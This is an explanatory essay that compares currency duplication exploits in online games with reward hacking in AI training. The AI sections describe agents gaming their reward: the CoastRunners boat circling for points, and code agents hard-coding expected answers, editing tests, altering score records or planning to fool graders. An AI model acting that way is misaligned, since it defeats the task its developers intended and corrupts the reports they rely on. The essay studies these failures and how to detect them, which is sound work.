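# What currency duplication exploits in virtual economies reveal about reward hacking

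## Game money and training rewards

A currency duplication exploit, or dupe, uses a software fault in an online game to create money that the game was not meant to produce. Players have found such faults since the late 1990s, and game companies have had to track down the extra money, repair the code and decide what to do about the players who got rich. Reward hacking is a similar problem in machine learning. An AI system in training receives a numerical score for its behaviour and finds a way to score highly that defeats the score's purpose. For instance, a program that should learn to write working code may learn to trick the tests instead.

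### Money in a game database

A virtual economy is the system of production and trade among players in a shared online world. Castronova (2001), an economist, described one in *Virtual Worlds* after spending several months playing EverQuest, a fantasy game with about 400,000 subscribers. He defined a virtual world as a program that lets many people interact at once, presents something like a physical place with limited resources, and persists. A persistent world keeps running when nobody is playing and keeps track of who owns what. Money could not exist without persistence, because nobody would work for coins that vanished when they stopped playing.

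Castronova concluded that players enjoy achievement and that achievement needs constraints, such as limits on resources. Earlier online spaces had let users build whatever they liked for free, and most had folded or survived on donations. Hundreds of thousands of people, however, were paying monthly fees for worlds in which a newcomer killed rats for hours and still could not afford a tunic. Castronova inferred this from a handful of commercial successes and failures and did not test it, but the idea has lasted. *Virtual Economies*, a textbook for game designers by Lehdonvirta and Castronova, treats the subject as one of artificially scarce goods. The scarcity is artificial because a server can write a billion coins into an account as easily as one, so coins are hard to get only as long as the software restricts them.

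The Court of Appeal's *R v Andrew Lakeman* (2026), a criminal case, describes where such money is stored. Prosecutors in England allege that Lakeman, a developer at Jagex, took about 705 billion gold pieces from 68 players' accounts in the game Old School RuneScape and sold them. Jagex is the game's operator, meaning that it runs the game and can change its code and records. Each player's gold exists as coded data in what the judges called a "digital ledger" on Jagex's servers. Virtual currency here means numbers in an operator's database that buy things inside the game. According to defence counsel, when one player hands gold to another, the software deletes the data that allocates the gold to the payer and writes new data that allocates it to the recipient. The total stays the same only if both changes take place.

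Players want game currency because it saves them time and buys things they cannot easily get alone. In Old School RuneScape, a player earns gold through tasks such as woodcutting and mining, then spends it on equipment that makes the character stronger and opens up new quests. Players also want prestige. Castronova thought that having better weapons than everyone else mattered more to them than having good weapons.

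Some players would rather buy gold with ordinary money than earn it by chopping wood. The sale of game currency or goods for ordinary money is known as real-money trading. Most operators forbid it, but Jagex permits one official route. A player can buy a bond from the company, priced at £6 during the period the case covers, and exchange it with another player for gold. The Court of Appeal valued a bond at about 13 million gold pieces, which might take some 15 hours to earn by ordinary play. On the forbidden outside market, buyer and seller agree a price on a website or chat service, the buyer pays there, and their characters then meet in the game to hand over the gold. The same 13 million pieces cost about £2.70 on that market, so an hour of woodcutting produced gold worth about 18 pence, which helps explain the appeal of making 13 million in a few seconds.

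Players were already selling game currency for real money in 2001. Castronova collected 616 completed auctions of EverQuest currency between May and September of that year and found an average price of $0.0107 for one platinum piece, which was then more than a Japanese yen. The handover worked as it does in RuneScape, except that the characters usually met in an abandoned building. More recently, Zheng (2026), in *Pay-to-Win Power*, interviewed four Chinese "gold farmers", who collect currency in World of Warcraft Classic and sell it against the operator's rules. An employee of a small studio reported earning around $480 to $950 a month. Two others, one of them a studio owner, reported about $1,300, compared with a national average wage that Zheng puts at $500. Four interviews are too few to establish what gold farmers typically earn, but they show that some people treat game gold as a product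 they can sell for a living.

Courts have begun to treat game money the same way. The trial judge in Lakeman's case ruled that gold pieces were not property that anyone could steal, partly because their supply is effectively infinite. The appeal judges disagreed. *From loot to litigation*, a note on the case by the law firm Wiggin, reports their observation that nobody caps the supply of paper clips either, and a paper clip is still property. The UK Supreme Court has since refused Lakeman permission to appeal, and in March 2026 the European Union's highest court ruled that selling game currency for real money is a taxable service.

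### Faucets, sinks and the money balance

Operators mostly use game rules to control how much of this money exists. A faucet is any rule that creates currency, and a sink is any rule that destroys it.

Ultima Online, which opened in 1997, was the first of these worlds to hold thousands of players on one server. *The In-game Economics of Ultima Online* (Simpson, 1999), written by a research fellow at Origin, the game's developer, describes how gold moved through it. Players could legitimately bring gold into the world by killing monsters that carried it or by selling goods to computer-controlled shopkeepers. Gold left the world when players bought things from shopkeepers, and much of it went on expensive house deeds. About six months after launch, the designers added vendors, automated stalls that sold a player's goods while the player was offline and removed some gold from the world by charging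 a fee. Trade between two players moved gold without changing the total.

The designers of Ultima Online were reluctant to let shopkeepers' purchases become a faucet. At first each shopkeeper tracked its cash and tried to make a profit, which limited what it could spend. But characters became better tailors by sewing, so players sewed enormous numbers of shirts that nobody wanted and took them to the shops. Players complained of a bug when shops refused the shirts, and shops that bought them went broke. The designers eventually stopped requiring shopkeepers to stay solvent and let them create gold to pay for the shirts. They kept a cap on purchases, about ten an hour, so that nobody could run a script that turned shirts into endless gold. Simpson thought the resulting inflation was barely noticeable, at least compared with the hyperinflation of the first months, when players had used a server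 fault to duplicate gold.

The whole arrangement obeys a simple piece of arithmetic, the money balance:

M(t) = M(0) + total created by faucets − total destroyed by sinks

Here M(0) is the amount of money in the world at the start, M(t) is the amount at a later time t, and the two totals cover the period in between. Suppose a world starts the month with 10 million coins. Monsters and shopkeepers create 3 million, and house deeds and vendor fees destroy 2 million. The database should then hold 11 million. If it holds 14 million, either somebody has miscounted or 3 million coins came from something other than a faucet.

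Even an operator that keeps careful accounts can miscount its money supply. The space game EVE Online publishes its faucets, sinks and money supply every month (EVE Online, *Monthly Economic Report*, April 2026). Yet EVE Online's *Monthly Economic Report* (2025) for October noted that two of its charts disagreed because they drew on separate data sources. The Nosy Gamer (2025), a blog by a player who follows these figures, found that in the November edition the chart of sinks and faucets gave a money supply of 2,379.4 trillion ISK, the game's currency, while the raw data file gave 2,614.5 trillion. The chart was 9 percent too low, enough to turn 5.5 percent growth into an apparent fall of 4 percent, because nobody had updated an end-of-month figure since 30 August.

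The formula also needs another term if M counts only the money of people who are currently playing, because M then jumps when a rich player returns after a year away, even though no faucet has added money. An operator who leaves this term out could mistake a month when many players return for a very large theft. The Nosy Gamer's *Changes Are Coming To EVE Online's Monthly Economic Report* (2025) describes a measure that combines the net effect of players leaving and returning with anything the operator's staff add or remove. For November 2025 the blog put it at 112.2 trillion ISK, or 4.5 percent of the money supply.

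### Reinforcement learning and its rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in some situation, such as a frame of a video game or a request to fix a bug, and a grader turns the result into a number called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent's internal settings to make actions that led to a high reward more likely and those that led to a low reward less likely. This cycle often repeats many thousands of times. Epoch AI, a research group, describes current practice with language models similarly. The model attempts a task, and the grader is typically either a unit test, which is a short program that checks whether a piece of code does its job, or a second language model that marks the attempt against a list of criteria.

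Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a programming task, and the reward is 1 if the code passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Three attempts pass, so the average reward is 0.3. In one common family of methods, the algorithm scores each attempt by subtracting the average from its reward, which gives +0.7 for each success and −0.3 for each failure. It then makes the actions in each attempt more or less likely according to that score. Now suppose that two of the successes contain real solutions, while the third contains code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. All three get +0.7, because the score depends only on the rewards. If the trick works on every task in the training set and honest programming works on a fifth of them, the trick will be reinforced more often and may well become the agent's usual approach.

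The reward channel consists of the state of the environment, the grader, and the record of the score, which together turn the agent's action into the number that the algorithm finally uses. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) points out that every objective has a physical form somewhere, for instance as code on a computer. An agent inside a sealed simulator cannot reach that code, but an agent that acts in the real world might be able to, and its designers may have assumed without saying so that it can't. Like a gold piece in a game, a reward is an entry in a machine and is only as trustworthy as the software that writes it.

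Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the designers meant the reward to measure. The best-known example is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players try to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that a high score would go with good racing. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way down the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

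Krakovna and colleagues trace the result to reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent some reward on the way to a goal so that it can learn before reaching it. Shaping can change which behaviour earns the most reward, as it did in the lagoon. The game's software worked and counted every target correctly, so the boat is more like the players who sold shirts to shopkeepers than the ones who cloned gold. There is some dispute about what counts as reward hacking. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the problem as training that settles on unintended solutions that bring a high reward, which is broad enough to include the boat.

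The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes more recent agents that write the expected answers into their code, attack the tests themselves, or reason explicitly about how to fool the grader, sometimes while referring to the instruction that told them not to. The people Epoch AI interviewed about building training tasks named resistance to reward hacking as a key sign of quality and said that achieving it took a lot of reworking.

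Game operators and AI developers therefore share a problem. Each keeps a number that stands for something else. Thirteen million gold pieces stand for about fifteen hours of mining and woodcutting, and a reward of 1 stands for a working program, but the number alone doesn't show whether the mining or programming happened. Meanwhile, players and agents keep trying to raise it. Game operators have dealt with the consequences for more than 25 years, and much of their experience is on the public record. What can AI developers learn from that record about the problems they have now and those still to come?

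## What counts as duplication and what counts as reward hacking

Players get rich in online games in many ways that operators dislike, and most of them involve no duplication. CCP, which runs EVE Online, publishes a list of forbidden tricks called *Known & Declared Exploits*. Much of it concerns combat, such as leaving empty ships around to distract the game's police. One entry forbids players to generate new Tech II Blueprint Originals by any method. These items let their owners manufacture advanced equipment, and the game no longer creates them. Their number can fall but should never rise, so if CCP counted more of them than the day before, it would know that something had gone wrong in the software.

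### Duplication and the money balance

The same reasoning works for currency, except that currency does have legitimate sources. A duplication exploit uses a software fault to create currency or goods outside every faucet. The fault doesn't have to copy an original, so writing 500 coins into an empty account counts just as turning 500 coins into 1,000 does. An employee who refunds a player's lost coins also adds money outside the faucets, but does so on purpose, and the operator should record refunds separately in its accounts.

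Other activities can look like duplication because they also make a player suspiciously rich. Farming means repeating a permitted money-making activity for hours. Market manipulation means moving prices to take money from other players. Players can also abuse a badly set faucet, a rule that pays out more than its designers intended.

The money balance can separate duplication from other exploits. Suppose a virtual world starts the day with 1,000 coins. Wolves are the only faucet, or source of new coins. Players kill 100 wolves that day, and each drops 2 coins. Shop fees are the only sink, and they destroy 100 coins. The server logs every drop and fee, so the operator can calculate how many coins the database should hold at midnight: 1,000 + 200 − 100 = 1,100.

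| What happens that day | Faucets | Sinks | Ledger total | Database total | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play | 200 | 100 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 0 |
| Farming: one player kills 50 extra wolves | 300 | 100 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 |
| Market manipulation: one player buys all the iron and resells it at triple the price | 200 | 100 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 0 |
| Faulty faucet: a typing error makes wolves drop 20 coins | 2,000 | 100 | 2,900 | 2,900 | 0 |
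| Duplication: a crash leaves 300 coins with both payer and recipient | 200 | 100 | 1,100 | 1,400 | 300 |

In the duplication case, a player hands 300 coins to a friend, and the server crashes after saving the friend's new balance but before saving the player's own. Both now have the 300 coins, and the ledger shows no source for the extra 300, such as a drop from a killed wolf.

The faulty faucet adds six times as much money as the duplication (1,800 coins against 300), yet the accounts balance because the server logged every 20-coin drop. The error shows only in the abnormal flow of coins from wolves, which was 2,000 that day instead of the usual 200. Heavy farming also raises that flow, so coins per wolf is a better measure for an operator to check. It stays at 2 when somebody farms and jumps to 20 when somebody mistypes the setting. The operator still can't tell from the database whether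 20 is wrong, because the database now lists 20 as a wolf's value, so someone has to know that the designers meant 2.

Goods need the same check. Suppose a player duplicates a sword and sells both copies to a shopkeeper for 150 coins each. The coin ledger still balances, because it records two ordinary purchases. The fault appears only in a sword ledger, which shows that the blacksmiths made one sword and the shopkeeper bought two.

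### EVE Online's faction-warfare scheme

In 2012, five EVE Online players made an enormous profit by combining market manipulation, which the game allowed, with a faucet whose output depended on market prices.

In EVE Online's faction warfare, players enlist in the militias of rival computer-run empires. They had earned loyalty points from activities such as missions, and the Inferno expansion began to award them points for killing enemy players. The points are a second currency, which players spend in a faction's store on equipment they can sell to other players for ISK. *The FW Exploit 2012* (2012), a ruling by CCP's security team, explains that the reward for a kill depended on the value of whatever the killer destroyed. The game took that value from a list of average prices, which a database job calculated from recent purchases.

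*Goons 4x4ing through the Sandbox* (Aryth, 2012) gives the players' account. The formula awarded one point for every 10,000 ISK of listed value. The designers assumed a point would be worth 1,000 ISK, so a player who blew up a friend's ship would get back only a tenth of what the pair had lost. Aryth's group read the formula before the expansion came out and decided that dividing by 10,000 would not be enough to prevent a profit.

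They enlisted spare characters in opposing militias, filled freighters with minerals and had one character destroy another's ship. At first, a bug doubled the reward because the game paid for cargo that survived the explosion as well as cargo that didn't, and the players could collect the surviving cargo and blow it up again. They also donated points to the Minmatar faction until it reached a tier that halved the prices in its store. A datacore from the store then cost 25 points and 25,000 ISK. CCP's list valued it at 317,000 ISK, so destroying one should have earned 31.7 points, but with the bug it earned about 63.5. Aryth reckoned that the group was buying points at 1,390 ISK each and selling them for one and a half times as much.

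CCP soon fixed the double payment, and when the scheme stopped making money, the group turned to the price list. They guessed that it used a game-wide 90-day average, and tested this on a nearly worthless implant that changed hands only five to ten times in 90 days. They traded it among themselves for billions of ISK, and its listed value shot up. They then picked an unwanted item from the store, bought it repeatedly at absurd prices in a remote part of space, and waited for the list to update. Once it did, blowing up haulers full of the item produced points at 81 ISK each.

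The group said it had made more than five trillion ISK, which Engadget valued at $175,000 based on the price of game time. Sean Conover of CCP told Prima Games that the points farmed were in the "low single-digit billions" and doubted that anyone had really calculated the total. The two figures roughly agree, since two or three billion points at 2,000 ISK each would be worth four to six trillion ISK.

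Engadget's *CCP addresses EVE faction warfare exploit, players punished* (2012) said the line between exploit and gameplay was unclear in this case because EVE had always let players manipulate markets. CCP still ruled the scheme an exploit because players "could print LP, even if ISK was provided as an input". It confiscated the points and the items bought with them, returned the ISK the five players had put in, and left their accounts in good standing because they had reported the problem themselves. The player who made the report also received the usual reward. But the five had used the scheme for about two weeks before reporting it, and CCP said they should have reported it before they started.

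The scheme abused a badly set faucet whose setting, unusually, players could change themselves. It was not duplication by the balance test, because every loyalty point came from the kill reward, which applied its formula to the current price list. The scheme also didn't add to the supply of ISK. The five players got their ISK by selling store goods to other players, and the store's charges destroyed some. The abnormal flow was still obvious in CCP's graph of points earned in 2012, which has a huge spike lasting about two weeks.

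The double payment at the start is closer to duplication, though whether it counts depends partly on how much the operator records. A ledger that logged only points would have balanced, so the operator would have had to compare points with cargo destroyed to see that there were twice as many points as there should have been.

CCP's repairs to the price calculation did not stop the manipulation. EVE Online's *Exploit Notification* (2023) reports that within two weeks of another expansion, players were again manipulating prices and destroying their own characters, sometimes hundreds of times, to farm loyalty points. CCP issued warnings, confiscated the proceeds, and now lists the practice as an exploit.

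### The Blackmaw Hold loot bug

Blizzard faced a similar problem in November 2026, about two weeks after it launched World of Warcraft: Forever. Elite enemies in the game are much harder to kill than ordinary ones and drop better loot. In a dungeon called Blackmaw Hold, a large group of ordinary enemies, the Blackmaw Devotees, dropped the full loot of elites.

A player strong enough to go in alone could gather a big pack of Devotees, kill them all with one area spell, collect coins and weapons, then reset the dungeon and start again. Output Lag's *WoW* (2026), a report from a games news site, describes a video in which a player's log showed about 25 resets in seven hours. The income claimed in the video was 160 gold an hour. Another player reported 50 silver a kill, compared with 5 silver in an older dungeon. At 50 silver a kill and 100 silver to the gold piece, making 160 gold would take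 320 kills an hour. Most of the profit came from selling the weapons to shopkeepers.

Players said that members of top guilds had known about the farm for days and kept quiet. The video appeared on 16 November, and within hours the Devotees stopped dropping loot. Blizzard left the change out of that day's list of fixes but published an explanation on 17 November. According to Output Lag, Blizzard had placed "economy locks" on the accounts of a couple of hundred players the day before, so that their gold could not spread while it investigated. *Blizzard Locks World of Warcraft* (Kicevski, 2026) dates the locks to the 17th. Blizzard was now removing the gold, including what players had made from shopkeepers, and suspending the heaviest abusers. One player reported that four guild members had been suspended for one to three days.

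Blizzard targeted players who had recognised the mistake and spent long periods killing nothing but Devotees. It said that people who ran the dungeon a few times and happened to get the extra loot had done nothing wrong. It also did not object to efficient farming in itself. GamesRadar+'s *Blizzard swings ban hammer at World of Warcraft* reports that the company described such farming as something that has "always been part of the game".

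One streamer, who had shown 4,322 gold on screen, defended the farm by saying that the Devotees dropped the same loot as similar creatures elsewhere in the game: "OP Farm yes, bugged/exploitative no." ("OP" means overpowered.) He had a point about the accounting, since every coin came from a monster or a shopkeeper, both of them faucets, and the ledger would balance. Only the tenfold yield per kill would stand out. But other dungeons reduced the loot from ordinary enemies, and this one didn't. He had also told viewers earlier that he would "abuse" the farm before Blizzard weakened it, so he evidently expected Blizzard to call it a mistake.

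Blizzard often adjusts faucets without accusing anyone. On 10 November it cut the price that shopkeepers paid for iron grenades from 5 silver to 1 silver 25 copper. A ledger would show the grenades and the Devotees in the same way, as payments made by a game rule at the rate then in force. The Devotees differed in that Blizzard said their loot was never intended and judged that certain players knew this.

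### Three kinds of reward hacking

Cases of reward hacking can be divided in a similar way. Suppose an agent has to write a program that sorts lists, and receives a reward of 1 if the program passes a set of tests.

If the tests use only three lists, a program that prints three stored answers will pass. The flaw here is in the reward definition, because the tests run as written but a program can pass them without being able to sort. The CoastRunners boat is another example of a flawed reward definition.

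Alternatively, the tests might be thorough but the training environment might have a fault, such as failing to wipe the disk between attempts. The agent finds a finished program from an earlier attempt and hands it in. The program does sort lists, but the agent didn't write it. Agents can also exploit simulated physics. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, mentions an agent controlling a simulated runner that learned to cartwheel and beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

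An agent might also interfere with the grader or the score record, by editing the tests so that they always pass or changing a 0 to a 1 in the score file. Skalse and colleagues call this reward tampering and treat it as a special case of reward hacking. Other researchers contrast tampering with "reward gaming", where the agent gets undeserved reward without corrupting anything. Skalse and colleagues find that distinction somewhat imprecise, because designers could in principle write a reward that accounts for tampering and forbids it, and any successful tampering would then also be a flaw in the reward definition.

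One of their examples falls on this border. A robot learning to grasp an object placed itself between the object and the camera, which tricked the model that judged its success. It did nothing to the camera or the model. One could blame the designers for rewarding the appearance of a grasp, or the robot for blocking the camera's view. EVE's price list raises the same difficulty, since the five players didn't change CCP's formula, only a number it used.

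### When a reward is hackable

Skalse and colleagues also give a formal definition that covers all of these cases. A policy is an agent's complete rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness, and J is the total reward that a policy earns on average. The true reward measures what the designers want, and the proxy is the reward that training actually uses. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, A and B, such that

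J_proxy(A) < J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) > J_true(B)

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises it and lowers the true reward. If no such change exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the robot's proxy reward counts only the attic. Policy A cleans the bedroom and kitchen, for a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. Policy B cleans only the attic, for a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Training that moves the robot from A to B raises its proxy reward but leaves the owner with one clean room instead of two.

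Now suppose the designers reward the robot for cleaning the attic and the bedroom but still leave out the kitchen. This proxy is unhackable if the robot must either clean a room or not. Any policy with a higher proxy reward cleans at least one more of the two rewarded rooms. At worst, it skips a kitchen that the other policy would have cleaned, and the kitchen matters no more than either of the other rooms, so the owner never ends up worse off.

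That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. For example, under policy A the robot cleans only the kitchen, for a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. Under policy B it tosses a coin, cleans the attic on heads and does nothing on tails. Policy B averages 0.5 on both measures, so switching from A to B raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that something like this nearly always happens. If the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only when one of the two rewards is trivial, giving every policy the same total, or when the two are equivalent, ranking all policies in the same order. The paper's abstract mentions only the trivial case, but the theorem allows both. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action.

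The reason is geometric. Each policy can be treated as a point on a map, whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. Total reward is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that action in that situation, so each reward function forms an even slope across the map. Given two reward functions, unless one slope is flat or both run in the same direction, some small step always goes up one and down the other. An agent that can adjust its action probabilities by tiny amounts can take that step.

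Considering only policies with close to the best possible proxy score, or only policies that are almost free of randomness, does not help, because both restrictions still allow small policy changes in every direction. But if the set of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it.

The theorem shows that a hackable proxy makes hacking possible, but training may never find a policy that does it. Skalse and colleagues point out that their definition is strict, arguably too strict, because it counts any disagreement between the two rewards, however small or far-fetched. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change but left the plates dirty would score badly on dishes and very well on human welfare. That possibility is enough to make the dish reward hackable, although no one expects a robot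 to discover such a policy while learning to wash dishes. The result does show that designers can't make a simplified reward perfectly safe just by choosing carefully which details to leave out.

### Matching the two sets of terms

Gold in a game is a hackable proxy too. A player who gives up ordinary dungeons for packs of Devotees earns more gold while doing less of what Blizzard wanted players to do. The same is true of a player who duplicates gold. The formal definition compares only totals, so separating a faulty faucet from duplication requires looking at how the player's gold increased.

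| In the game | In training | What a recount shows |
|---|---|---|
| Farming a permitted activity | Earning high reward by doing the task well | Nothing wrong, correctly |
| Market manipulation between players | No counterpart for a single agent | Nothing, because money only changes hands |
| Badly set faucet (Blackmaw Hold) | Flawed reward definition (CoastRunners) | Nothing, because the rule paid what it said |
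| Faucet whose inputs players control (EVE, 2012) | Reward based on something the agent can alter | Nothing, unless somebody checks the inputs |
| Duplication of coins or goods | Fault in the environment | A surplus, if the records cover everything in the world |
| Direct change to an account balance | Interference with the grader or score record | A mismatch, if a clean copy exists |

Duplication corresponds least closely to environment faults. A game coin is both an object in the world and an entry in the accounts, while in training, the environment, the grader and the score record are separate. Duplicating coins resembles exploiting an environment fault if a grader later counts the agent's coins, but it resembles interfering with the score record if the coin total is itself the reward.

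Reward also doesn't circulate. Agents don't spend it, pay fees with it or give it to each other, so no stock of reward carries over from one day to the next, and nobody can balance it as they would a money supply. The nearest substitute is to rerun a clean copy of the tests on every saved program and compare the results with the recorded rewards. If the record shows 100 passes and the rerun gives 90, something has probably altered ten scores. But when the tests are too easy, the rerun matches the record, just as the wolf ledger balances at 20 coins a drop. The rerun also matches when the agent has handed in an old program from the disk. Catching the old program requires a log of the files in the environment, much as catching the duplicated sword required a ledger for swords.

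Finally, both operators judged players partly by what they knew and what they did about it. Blizzard excused people who had profited by accident, and CCP spared the accounts of players who had come forward. Skalse and colleagues' definition depends on neither. Under it, an agent that stumbles into a high-scoring lagoon and an agent that plans how to fool its grader have done the same thing.

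## The software faults that create money

Duplicating gold requires a mistake in the operator's software, and the same few kinds of mistake have turned up in games that different companies wrote years apart. Some programs store a sum of money in a variable too small to hold it. Others copy a player from one server to another before deleting the original, or accept false information from the player's computer.

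### Numbers too large for their storage

Computers usually store each number in a fixed amount of space, often 32 binary digits, or bits. This is enough for any whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295. If a program adds 1 to the largest number, the result is 0, just as an old car's mileage counter goes from 999,999 to 000,000. Programmers call this an integer overflow. In effect, the computer subtracts 2^32, or 4,294,967,296, until the number fits, so a program that tries to store 5 billion ends up with 705,032,704.

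In May 2013 an overflow let players of Diablo III, a fantasy action game from Blizzard, create trillions of gold. The game had an official auction house where players could sell items and gold for dollars. Sellers offered gold in stacks of a fixed size and set a price per stack. On 7 May, Blizzard released patch 1.0.8 in the Americas, which raised the stack size from 1 million gold to 10 million.

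Game Developer, a trade site, published an account of the exploit with figures that a Reddit user had taken from a player's video. The player offered 600 stacks, or 6 billion gold, at $0.39 a stack. The auction appeared with only 1,705,032,704 gold for sale, which is 6 billion minus 2^32, and the game took only that amount from the player. When the player cancelled the auction, the game gave back the full 6 billion. For a player who had exactly 6 billion to begin with, one cycle would go like this:

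| Step | Change in the player's gold | Gold afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 6,000,000,000 |
| List 6 billion gold for sale | −1,705,032,704 | 4,294,967,296 |
| Cancel the auction | +6,000,000,000 | 10,294,967,296 |

The profit is 4,294,967,296 gold, and the player can start again at once. A smaller auction of 430 stacks would have cost about 5 million gold up front and returned 4.3 billion, for the same profit. Game Developer's account also shows a total of 420 billion gold, which would have taken about 98 cycles. Blizzard must have stored players' balances in a larger space than it used for auctions, because balances could go well past 4.3 billion without wrapping round.

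John Hight, the game's production director, confirmed the mechanism but gave no figures. In a statement reproduced in BlizzPro's *Diablo 3 Auction House Fixed, Banned Accounts, and Proceeds to Charity*, he blamed a coding error that caused "an overflow on cancelled auctions". The player's figures are easy to believe because the missing gold equals exactly 2^32.

Accounts of the exact limit differed. Slashdot's *Integer Overflow Bug Leads To Diablo III Gold Duping*, a news item with a long discussion among programmers, puts it at about 2.1 billion, which is the limit if a program reserves one of the 32 bits for a minus sign. The video doesn't show which limit is right, because 1,705,032,704 is below both and would look the same either way. An auction of 3 billion gold would have appeared correctly under the higher limit and as a negative number under the lower one.

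### Why a bigger stack exposed old code

The coding error existed before the patch, but two price limits had kept auctions too small to trigger it. Blizzard set a minimum price of $0.25 per stack and a maximum of $250 per auction, so nobody could offer more than 1,000 stacks at once. At $0.39 per stack, the limit was 641.

| Stack size | Introduced | Largest auction at $0.25 a stack | Largest auction at $0.39 a stack |
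|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 gold | 2012 | 100 million | 64.1 million |
| 1 million gold | August 2012 | 1 billion | 641 million |
| 10 million gold | May 2013 | 10 billion | 6.41 billion |

Only the 10-million stack allowed an auction above 4.29 billion gold. The $250 cap limited how much money could change hands in one sale. There is no sign that Blizzard meant it to prevent an overflow, but it did so as long as 4.29 billion gold cost more than $250.

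Inflation removed that protection. An article from the free-market Mises Institute traces how Diablo III's gold lost its value during the game's first year. Automated players collected gold around the clock, and the game had too few ways to take it out of circulation. By early 2013 the official price had fallen to its floor of $0.25 per million, so sellers on outside websites undercut it. Their price dropped from $0.20 to $0.05 per million between February and March. Blizzard then put ten times as much gold in a stack, which allowed its own price to fall to a tenth of the old floor. It also raised the largest possible auction tenfold.

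Volunteers had spent weeks trying out the patch on a public test server. But Blizzard added the new stack size at the last minute, according to Game Developer, and it never went through public testing. Even if it had, testers might have missed the fault. A tester who listed 50 stacks and then cancelled would have got back the same 500 million gold. The profit appeared only above 429 stacks, and few people had enough gold to list that many.

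### From the patch to the audit

PC Gamer's *New Diablo 3 patch goes live, brings with it gold duping bug* reported that players were exploiting the bug within eighteen hours of the patch. A popular streamer demonstrated it, and others followed. Some players bought items with the duplicated gold and sold them for dollars.

After confirming the problem, Blizzard closed the auction houses in the Americas and suspended gold trading. Hight said the team wrote, tested and released a fix the same day, and that other regions received the patch without the bug. The auction houses stayed closed while staff audited every transaction from the period. Blizzard also locked the accounts of suspected exploiters and of collaborators who were holding gold or items for them. It then banned some accounts and restored others to an earlier state.

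By Blizzard's count, only 415 players had used the exploit for personal gain. Many other players asked for a general rollback, which would have returned the whole game to its state before the patch. Blizzard decided against it because the servers would have been down for a long time and everyone would have lost their progress since Tuesday over the actions of a few hundred people. The company chose instead to trace the gold through its records and remove it account by account.

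By the time of Hight's statement, Blizzard had recovered more than 85 percent of the excess gold from the accounts involved. It was still looking for the rest, which could be up to 150 billion gold for every trillion that players had created. Blizzard let honest players' purchases and sales stand, and donated the exploiters' auction proceeds and its own fees on those sales to a children's hospital charity. It also audited its code for similar mistakes.

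Prices give a rough idea of the damage. The Mises Institute's article lists five items, four of which became more expensive during the exploit. A radiant star amethyst, for example, averaged 41.2 million gold in the first six days of May and 85.8 million on the 7th and 8th, then fell to 26.1 million by 15 May. By then, three of the five items were cheaper than just before the patch, and two were more expensive. Five items are too few to show that the economy had recovered, but whatever gold Blizzard had missed was not keeping all prices up.

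When the auction houses reopened, the stack size was back at 1 million gold. Softpedia reported that Blizzard called this temporary and blamed a bug in how the game displayed larger stacks. DiabloWiki's *Patch 1.0.8a* records that another patch restored the 10-million stack on 14 May, a week after the original patch. The larger stack was harmless in itself, and Blizzard could restore it once the auction code could handle the sums.

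### When an overflow costs players money

The same limit had caused the opposite problem in EverQuest more than five years earlier. Players sold each other goods in a marketplace called the bazaar. In December 2007 the operator, Sony Online Entertainment, discovered that anyone who made a sale worth more than 4,294,967 platinum pieces received less than the full price. Ten Ton Hammer's *EverQuest* (2007) gives the example of a player selling 20 bottles of water at 214,750 platinum each. The seller should have received 4,295,000 platinum but would instead "lose lots of platinum".

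One platinum piece is worth 1,000 copper pieces, and 4,294,967 platinum is almost exactly 2^32 copper, so the bazaar was probably adding up sales in copper and storing the total in 32 bits. If so, the 20 bottles came to 4,295,000,000 copper, which wrapped round to 32,704, and the seller received about 33 platinum for a sale worth more than 4 million.

An overflow can create or destroy money, depending on where the program uses the shrunken number. In Diablo III, the game took the shrunken amount from the seller but refunded the correct amount, which created money. In EverQuest, the game paid the seller the shrunken amount. If the buyer had paid in full, the difference vanished, and the bug acted as an accidental sink.

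Numbers can also wrap round at the bottom. If a program stores gold as a 32-bit number that can't be negative, a player who has 100 gold and loses 101 ends up with 4,294,967,295. One reader on Slashdot remembered this happening in August 2004 in Kingdom of Loathing, a small browser game that uses meat as money. An item normally took away a little of the player's meat, but a player who used it with no meat ended up with nearly the maximum amount.

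The obvious fix is to check that the player has enough money before subtracting any, but another reader pointed out that a large program adds and subtracts money in many places, and programmers must remember the check in every one, including those they write later. That reader suggested putting all the arithmetic for money in one piece of code that rejects impossible results. This works only if programmers also use that code for intermediate steps, such as multiplying the size of a stack by the number of stacks. If they multiply in ordinary 32-bit numbers and convert the answer afterwards, the program can store the wrong amount without reporting an error.

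### Copies left behind at a server boundary

Ultima Online's duplication bugs mostly came from the way it split one world across several servers. An early 1996 test version supported around 250 players at a time. The developers then rewrote the server software to support 2,500 to 3,000 players per world, and had to invent a way to join separate pieces of map without a visible seam. Ultima Codex's *The Making of Ultima Online* quotes Raph Koster, who became the game's lead designer, as saying that the borders between pieces caused bugs for years.

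Each piece of the map ran on its own copy of the server program. When a character walked from one piece to the next, the system copied the character and all its belongings to the other server, according to Koster's *Continuous maps*. Events near the border had to be visible from both sides, so each server also mirrored what was happening on the other, sometimes imperfectly.

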